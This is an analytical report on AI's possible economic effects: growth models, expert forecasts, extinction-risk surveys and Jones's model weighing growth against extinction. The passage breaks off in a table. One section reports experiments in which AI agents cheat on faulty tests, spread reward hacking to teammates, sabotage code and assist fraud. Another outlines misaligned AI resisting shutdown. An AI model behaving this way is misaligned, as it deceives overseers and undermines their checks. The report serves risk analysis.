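Only one person at a time can use a laptop, but everyone can use the design of a vaccine at once. Jones (2025), in *A.I. & Economic Growth*, therefore ties living standards to the total number of ideas, and the number of ideas to the number of people looking for them. He writes growth as a product:

growth = research productivity × research effort.

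Bloom and colleagues measured research effort and research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for more than four decades. The number of researchers behind this growth rose about 18-fold, so each contributed roughly an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. In the American economy as a whole, too, growth has stayed at 2% only because rising research effort has offset falling research productivity.

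Human institutions can't sustain this growth forever if populations stop growing. Global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s, according to World Bank figures cited in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026). Jones points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet never lifted American growth above 2%, and suggests that they may have kept it from slowing. AI could be the next such invention, in which case it would add a good deal to incomes without visibly accelerating growth. If AI held growth at 2% when it would otherwise fall to 1%, people would be 64% richer after 50 years than without AI.

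### How AI researchers could make growth explode

For much of history, economic growth sped up. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop weakened around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore it, because a company can add AI researchers by buying computers and running more copies of them. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

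Erdil and Besiroglu show why copying workers matters so much. Suppose an economy could double its workers as easily as its machines. Doubling both would double output, much as a second identical factory doubles production. Bloom's figures imply that doubling research as well would eventually raise productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Output would then be 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as large, enough to pay for more than twice as many machines and researchers, so the next round of growth would be bigger still.

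Today, investment can double the number of machines but not the number of workers. If machines account for a third of production, doubling them raises output by only 26%. Even if research could double too, output would rise by about 57%, which is too little to pay for another doubling, so growth would not keep accelerating. In the model, growth explodes once the inputs that money can multiply account for more than 68% of production, because research adds the equivalent of another 32% and the total then exceeds 100%. AI could push the share past 68% without doing every job.

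A second argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware matching a human brain's computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The United States produces about $180,000 of output per worker each year, so if software were as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would pay for itself within months. They calculate that an economy investing at least a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is very rough, and the $15,000 doesn't cover a robot body for physical work.

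Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people. None ruled out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned that this estimate applied economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested them.

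Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that advances in one field of research can speed up others, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In their simulation, growth explodes within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. In a review, Trammell and Korinek put more weight on production. Machines that could build more machines would raise growth dramatically on their own, while automating research alone might not.

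AI ability could also take off well before the economy does. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. That could happen inside a few data centres while the rest of the economy changed little.

In many of these models, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which is impossible in a real economy. The models are more useful for showing what could start an acceleration than where it would end.

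### The tasks that stay slow

Computing power has become about 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2026), discussing an essay by Jones, asks whether anyone who had known in 1970 that this would happen would have predicted that the American economy would keep growing at 2% a year.

Jones explains it with weak links. The space shuttle Challenger was full of advanced technology, but a failed rubber seal destroyed it in 1986. Most production also depends on many tasks, and doing one of them extremely well can't make up for failing at another. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend more of their money on the tasks that remain expensive, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Computers are everywhere, yet their share of American national income has stayed at about 2 to 3% since 1985.

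Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describes a model he built with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate, even as the tasks left to humans approach zero. If machines take over every task in research, growth can explode, so it matters a great deal whether they can do the last few.

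Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain if some tasks became free. Let s be the share of spending that now goes to those tasks, and let σ measure how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Suppose tasks that account for 90% of spending become free, and σ is 0.5. The exponent is then 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.1 = 10. The same arithmetic applies to drug development, where trials would still take time even if discovery were instant.

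| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (90%) | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

A tenfold rise spread over 25 years would add almost 10% a year to growth. But it would happen only once, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They suggest that comforting a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten classroom may be among the last tasks left to people.

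The formula also leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged. If people had originally done all the tasks, and everyone displaced moved to the remaining tenth and did that work equally well, those tasks would get ten times as much labour and output could rise a hundredfold. Retraining that many people would take time.

Weak links also strengthen the case for AGI over narrow AI. With σ at 0.5, tools that made 90% of tasks free would multiply output by 10, and a general system that raised this to 99% would multiply it by 100. The extra nine percentage points would add ten times as much output as the first 90. This makes Aguirre's hope that people would lose little by stopping at tools look weaker, unless people would rather keep the last tasks for themselves.

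Jones and Tonetti based their forecast of how fast machines will take over tasks on an estimate of how fast they have done so since 1950. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines began doing them, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But this faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate.

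The slow case is sensitive to the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback between automation and new ideas, and growth explodes when it exceeds 1. In the slow case, which sets σ at 0.3, the feedback strength is 0.95. By their approximation, a σ of 0.5 would raise it to about 1.3 if nothing else changed. Other economists use 0.5, so whether a model predicts an explosion can depend on one disputed number that is hard to measure.

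### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts for AI range from barely noticeable to revolutionary, partly because they forecast different things. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His formula multiplies the share of work AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For instance, if AI made 5% of the economy's work 14% cheaper over ten years, productivity would rise by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Both estimates concern AI that companies might realistically adopt within a decade, so they belong in the baseline and are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI.

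Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about something much closer to AGI. In their rapid scenario, by 2030 AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or even days. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecasts of yearly US growth for 2045–2049 were:

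| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |

No group's median forecast was close to 10% annual growth, even if machines outperformed people at most things. If growth were 3.5% instead of 2.5%, people would be only 27% richer after 25 years than they would otherwise have been. If the economists are right, growth alone is a weak reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction.

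The economists were far from certain, though, and their typical range for the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, and the survey closed before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026. Nobody has experienced an economy with such capable AI, so steady growth in the past may have influenced the answers too much.

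The questions in other surveys are vaguer. 冷眸 reports that 54% of 94 economists polled by the *Financial Times* in October 2026 expected AI to bring significant growth and productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. In an earlier Clark Center poll, *AI and Growth*, 46% of American economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially raise income growth over the next decade, and 47% were uncertain. Respondents could have taken "substantially" to mean anything from half a percentage point to five.

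Moll and Imas think the capabilities explosion has already begun, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They argue that double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive progress from automated research.

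If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 17%. They are surely linked, since AI good enough to transform research would also be good at many other jobs. The fifth condition may not be necessary. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which American growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 with hardly any help from faster research. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, but physical tasks still slow down research, and research adds less than 1% to labour productivity.

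The Anthropic Institute published these scenarios without probabilities. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technology. In the extreme case, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, a gain of about $11 trillion a year, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Their total income hardly changes, so owners of capital receive almost all the gain. Unless governments redistributed some of it, most people would benefit much less than the growth figures suggest.

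### Looking for signs of a takeoff

If explosive growth is coming, AI should first become able to do much more paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is strong evidence of rapid progress on whole projects, but a client who can't tell which results are good still has to pay someone to check them all. The index also leaves out physical work, which includes many of the slow tasks.

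Another early sign would be AI speeding up AI research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters for a takeoff because labs can copy AI researchers much faster than they can build data centres, and better-chosen experiments would let them do more with the computers they have. But eight tasks can't show how much faster a whole laboratory would make progress, or how long the doubling will last.

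Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. Yet in a News International interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

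Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more research effort than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. A steady index is evidence against a takeoff at that laboratory so far, but it can't show what would happen once AI no longer needed people for the other 88%.

Business results have changed much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that access to better models doesn't quickly turn into profit. But profit is a poor measure of productivity, since competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show a large increase in profit at companies that already benefit.

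Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Danish study cited by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers used AI. Even if AI is the cause, companies can replace some entry-level workers without the economy growing fast.

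A jump in GDP would not necessarily mean that AI was making people more productive, because building data centres counts as output before anyone uses them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp rise in this investment but only small effects of AI on productivity so far. Most companies were using AI little or not at all. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled in late November expected continued growth and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession.

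Economic statistics could therefore remain ordinary well into a takeoff, but that would not make the takeoff safe, since the danger may arrive years before most of the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An AI that is superhuman at programming can't raise a factory's output much while other steps in production hold it back, but someone using it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory would need to break only one link.

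## Estimates of the danger, and what reducing it is worth

Applying the risk cutoff requires an estimate of p, the probability that building AGI ends in catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has such records for AGI. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that there are no closely related past events to count either. Published probabilities are therefore personal judgements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others use it to mean a permanent loss of human power.

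### What AI researchers think

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers of 2,778 of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they put one of three questions, chosen at random, to each researcher. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time allowed:

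| Cause and time in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If the baseline were worth 90% as much as success, the cutoff would be 10%, so building would look worthwhile at a median of 5% but not at a mean of 16.2%. The mean is better for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, and the median for someone who suspects that the extreme answers are mostly careless or partisan.

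The answers are also inconsistent, and small changes in wording evidently move them a lot. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

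Only 15% of the researchers replied, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation did not mention risk, that most respondents were paid $50, and that the median was still 5% among people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. These points are fairly convincing, although *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. That could be because worried people read more about safety. A more serious problem, which AI Impacts admits, is that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

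### Experts against forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to settle such disagreements by argument. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated various dangers and earned money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons, but hardly anyone changed their mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Mandel gives medians of 3% among 32 AI experts and 0.38% among 89 superforecasters.

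The two groups agreed more about how AI compares with other dangers. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear technology at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, so both groups rated AI a little over five times as dangerous as nuclear technology. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a neutral sample. Commenters on the announcement noted that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, among whom worry about extinction is common. About half the experts also dropped out. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how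 worried everyone else was. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and their skill may not carry over well to forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were no more accurate than the experts on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

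Other experts have made the same mistake. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which it did in 2026.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When researchers gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for odds rather than percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts doubts that its own figure is this sensitive, since someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

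### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
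|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This comparison is more useful for the decision than a single probability of doom, because the slow case resembles the baseline. It suggests that moving quickly to AGI adds about 8 percentage points of risk this century. With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, so their estimates also imply a background risk of very roughly 5%. However, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have a value well above zero in the cutoff formula, since most people would survive it.

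Shortly afterwards the institute asked the same panel about benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Suppose length of life were all that mattered, and the catastrophe killed everyone at once. Rapid progress would then be better if

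(1 − p) × 95 > 0.98 × 85,

which means a risk below about 12%. The forecast of 10% is just under that. But most people alive today will be dead by 2100 and would get less than the full ten years, and the sum ignores everyone who would never be born. The panel also expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat through 2040 however fast AI progressed.

Other recent figures are less alarming or less precise than they look. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and thought 18 of them were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, so Covid, which killed more than seven million people, would have qualified. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a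 Harvard audience gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same question the AI Impacts respondents were asked. People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models to estimate this risk. The median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Researchers' estimates vary much more, but the models learned from much the same texts, so their estimates are far from independent.

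### Four routes to harm

A single probability also doesn't distinguish between the dangers people fear. A misaligned system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend and resist being switched off. Terrorists or governments might misuse an obedient system, for example to design a virus deadlier than smallpox. A small group might use AI to seize power and keep it permanently, because they would no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal can bring down a ruler. Or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until they could no longer change course.

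The panel's and the tournament's questions count deaths, so they leave out the concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence, both of which could happen without killing anyone. AI Impacts' phrase "disempowerment of the human species" covers gradual loss of influence, but it is unclear whether it covers a dictatorship, because a few people would then have more power than ever.

Many experts take these omitted outcomes seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The institute's panel estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

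Leaving out bad outcomes other than extinction can reverse the decision. Suppose success is worth 100, the baseline 90, and extinction 0. With a 5% chance of extinction, building is worth 95 and looks better than the baseline. Adding a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 30 lowers the value of building to 0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × 30 = 88, which is worse than the baseline. Dictatorships can also arise without AGI, so an analyst would have to lower the baseline to account for them.

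### What experiments add

Experiments on existing systems can't measure p, but they can test assumptions behind the estimates, such as the assumption that AI agents working together will keep each other honest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. About 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every example of cheating they saw, 34% still cheated.

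Some results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, but only 2 did after two warnings from honest agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

Another assumption is that developers can keep harmful material out of training by screening the data. But screening removes only data identified as harmful, so data that looks harmless might pass and still make a model misaligned.

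Researchers have also seen misbehaviour more serious than cheating on a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents.

All of this falls far short of human extinction. To kill everyone, a system would need a goal or a user that led it to do so, the physical means, and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The experiments mainly show that some of the checks people might rely on are weak.

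How much that should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the results are if AGI leads to catastrophe than if it turns out well. Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the results are twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate rises to just under 6%. The smaller change seems more reasonable, because today's systems would probably have faults like these even if developers eventually fixed them.

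### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Even a small probability of catastrophe could justify spending a lot to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests that comparable spending could be worthwhile, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

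The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person.

But money may remove only part of the danger. In Jones's model, the risk that remains after spending is

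δ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ],

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, ξ is the fraction of that share that a whole year's GDP would remove, and n is total spending measured in years of GDP. Nobody knows these values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, choosing each value at random from a range:

| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
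|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even though the model counted only people alive today. The best level was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

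Spending nothing is best in the model when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where W is the value of the removable risk in years of income. In the main case, the rest of a person's life is worth about 120 years of income by the time the danger arrives. Half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 years, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the danger or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, it would be 0.6, and people should spend nothing.

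The 8% figure needs caution because the model apparently counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The optimal spending in the model's main case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. If the model included the full cost, the best level of spending would be zero whenever ξ × W is below 1, and in the main case it is 0.3.

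Some spending could still be justified. At a risk of 5%, the median among AI researchers, ξ × W would be 1.5. In the model, the first billion dollars is also hardly more effective than the hundredth, but in practice the cheapest precautions probably achieve much more per dollar. There is some evidence that safety work gets results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and Jones's slides on *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) list the effectiveness of spending as an open question.

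AI companies are unlikely to spend enough on safety on their own. If a 1% risk costs each person $100,000, it costs about 340 million Americans $34 trillion in total, and a company's owners would bear only a tiny part of that. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### Why this is not yet a case against building

Jones's spending model assumes that people will develop AI. In a 2024 model of growth and extinction, he examined how much risk is worth accepting to develop it. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death could reasonably accept that risk for something worth $200,000. If AGI carried the same risk and were worth $200,000 to each person, building it would be worthwhile even if nobody could make it safer.

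Successful safety spending strengthens the case for building, as a competent regulator would. With a baseline of 90 and a cutoff of 10%, safety work that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would make building worthwhile if it cost less than 2.

In the model, the best safety budget can be zero either because the danger is tiny or because money can't reduce it, so a zero budget doesn't show that the danger is small. With a 12% risk and no useful safety research to fund, the best budget would still be zero, and the only way to avoid the danger would be not to build, or to wait until someone found research worth funding.

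## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction

If nobody can remove the danger of extinction, people have to decide how much growth would make it worth accepting. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reduces that question to a calculation one can do by hand. Jones wants to find out which assumptions change the answer, not to settle whether to shut AI down. The most important assumptions are how fast extra wealth loses its value as people get richer and whether AI would lengthen lives. The baseline, which the paper holds fixed, can matter just as much.

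### How long to run the AI

Imagine a planner who wants people to be as well off as possible and can run a powerful AI for any number of years, T. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c for ever. Let u(c) be a person's well-being in a year, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

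e^(−δT) × u(c).

Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of AI has an expected cost of δ × u(c). It brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If an American aged 40 has 40 years left and a life is worth $10 million, a year is worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. The right-hand side is the growth AI brings per unit of risk.

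Jones sets the growth rate g at 10% a year, far above what most economists expect, and tries extinction risks δ of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up". At 1%, g/δ is 10, which is more than the starting v of 6, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, v rises because a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10. At 2%, g/δ is only 5, so the planner never starts it.

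How soon v reaches 10 depends on risk aversion, γ, a number for how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If today's consumption is 1 and v is 6, well-being is

- 6 + ln c for γ = 1 (log utility),
- 7 − 1/c for γ = 2,
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3.

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to well-being. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

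For log utility, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c is 4 and people are 55 times as rich as today. For γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner's choices are:

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

So a planner with log utility would take a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, and a planner with γ = 2 would stop after less than five years. Yet they agree about whether to start, because both value a year of life today at 6 years of consumption. With 10% growth, AI is worth starting if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, whatever γ is.

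Income changes that threshold. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

### Adding growth without AI

In this simple version, consumption grows only while the AI is running, which attributes to AI growth that people would have achieved anyway. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, corrects this by letting consumption grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and by spreading the risk over time. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and a planner with γ of 2 or 3 never starts it.

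The highest yearly risk of extinction worth taking for AI is lower if consumption would grow without it. Take γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%. If consumption never grew without AI, the future would be worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.02 = 300. A year of AI with a 1% risk of extinction would then have an expected loss of 3, and the permanent 10% rise in consumption would be worth 5. If consumption grew 2% a year without AI, the future would be worth 325 and the expected loss would be 3.25. AI would add only 8% to consumption, and this would be worth only 2 because people would be richer anyway. The highest yearly risk worth taking therefore falls from 1.7% to about 0.6%.

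Ordinary growth of 2% is therefore enough to change the answer from yes to no. The effect is smaller if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

With γ = 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much people consume. Suppose AI offered everyone infinite wealth at once, and the alternative was today's consumption for ever. The gamble would be worthwhile if

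(1 − p) × 7 > 6,

so the planner would refuse any risk above 1/7, or 14%. If consumption is going to grow without AI, the cutoff is lower still. With γ of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1, as do most economists who have estimated it from people's choices.

Those choices involve ordinary sums of money, however, so they are weak evidence of what people would do with a thousand times as much. Houlden notes another objection, from the economist Philip Trammell, that the ceiling may rise as people invent new things to buy. A person with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the planner would accept a risk of up to 25% in exchange for infinite wealth. This is probably the best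 argument for taking large risks for the sake of growth, because it makes the benefit depend on what AI could invent as well as how much it could produce.

Longer life is not subject to the limit on how much value extra consumption can add. Apart from discounting, a second century of life at today's standard of living is worth as much as the first, while doubling a fortune adds very little to well-being. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how many years people live.

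He shows this with a second model, in which the extinction risk comes only once, when people introduce AI. Consumption and mortality then follow their new paths for ever. The cutoff is 1 − B/A, as in the general rule, with A and B calculated from growth and mortality. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also halve mortality, so that people live 200 years on average. The cutoffs are:

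| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
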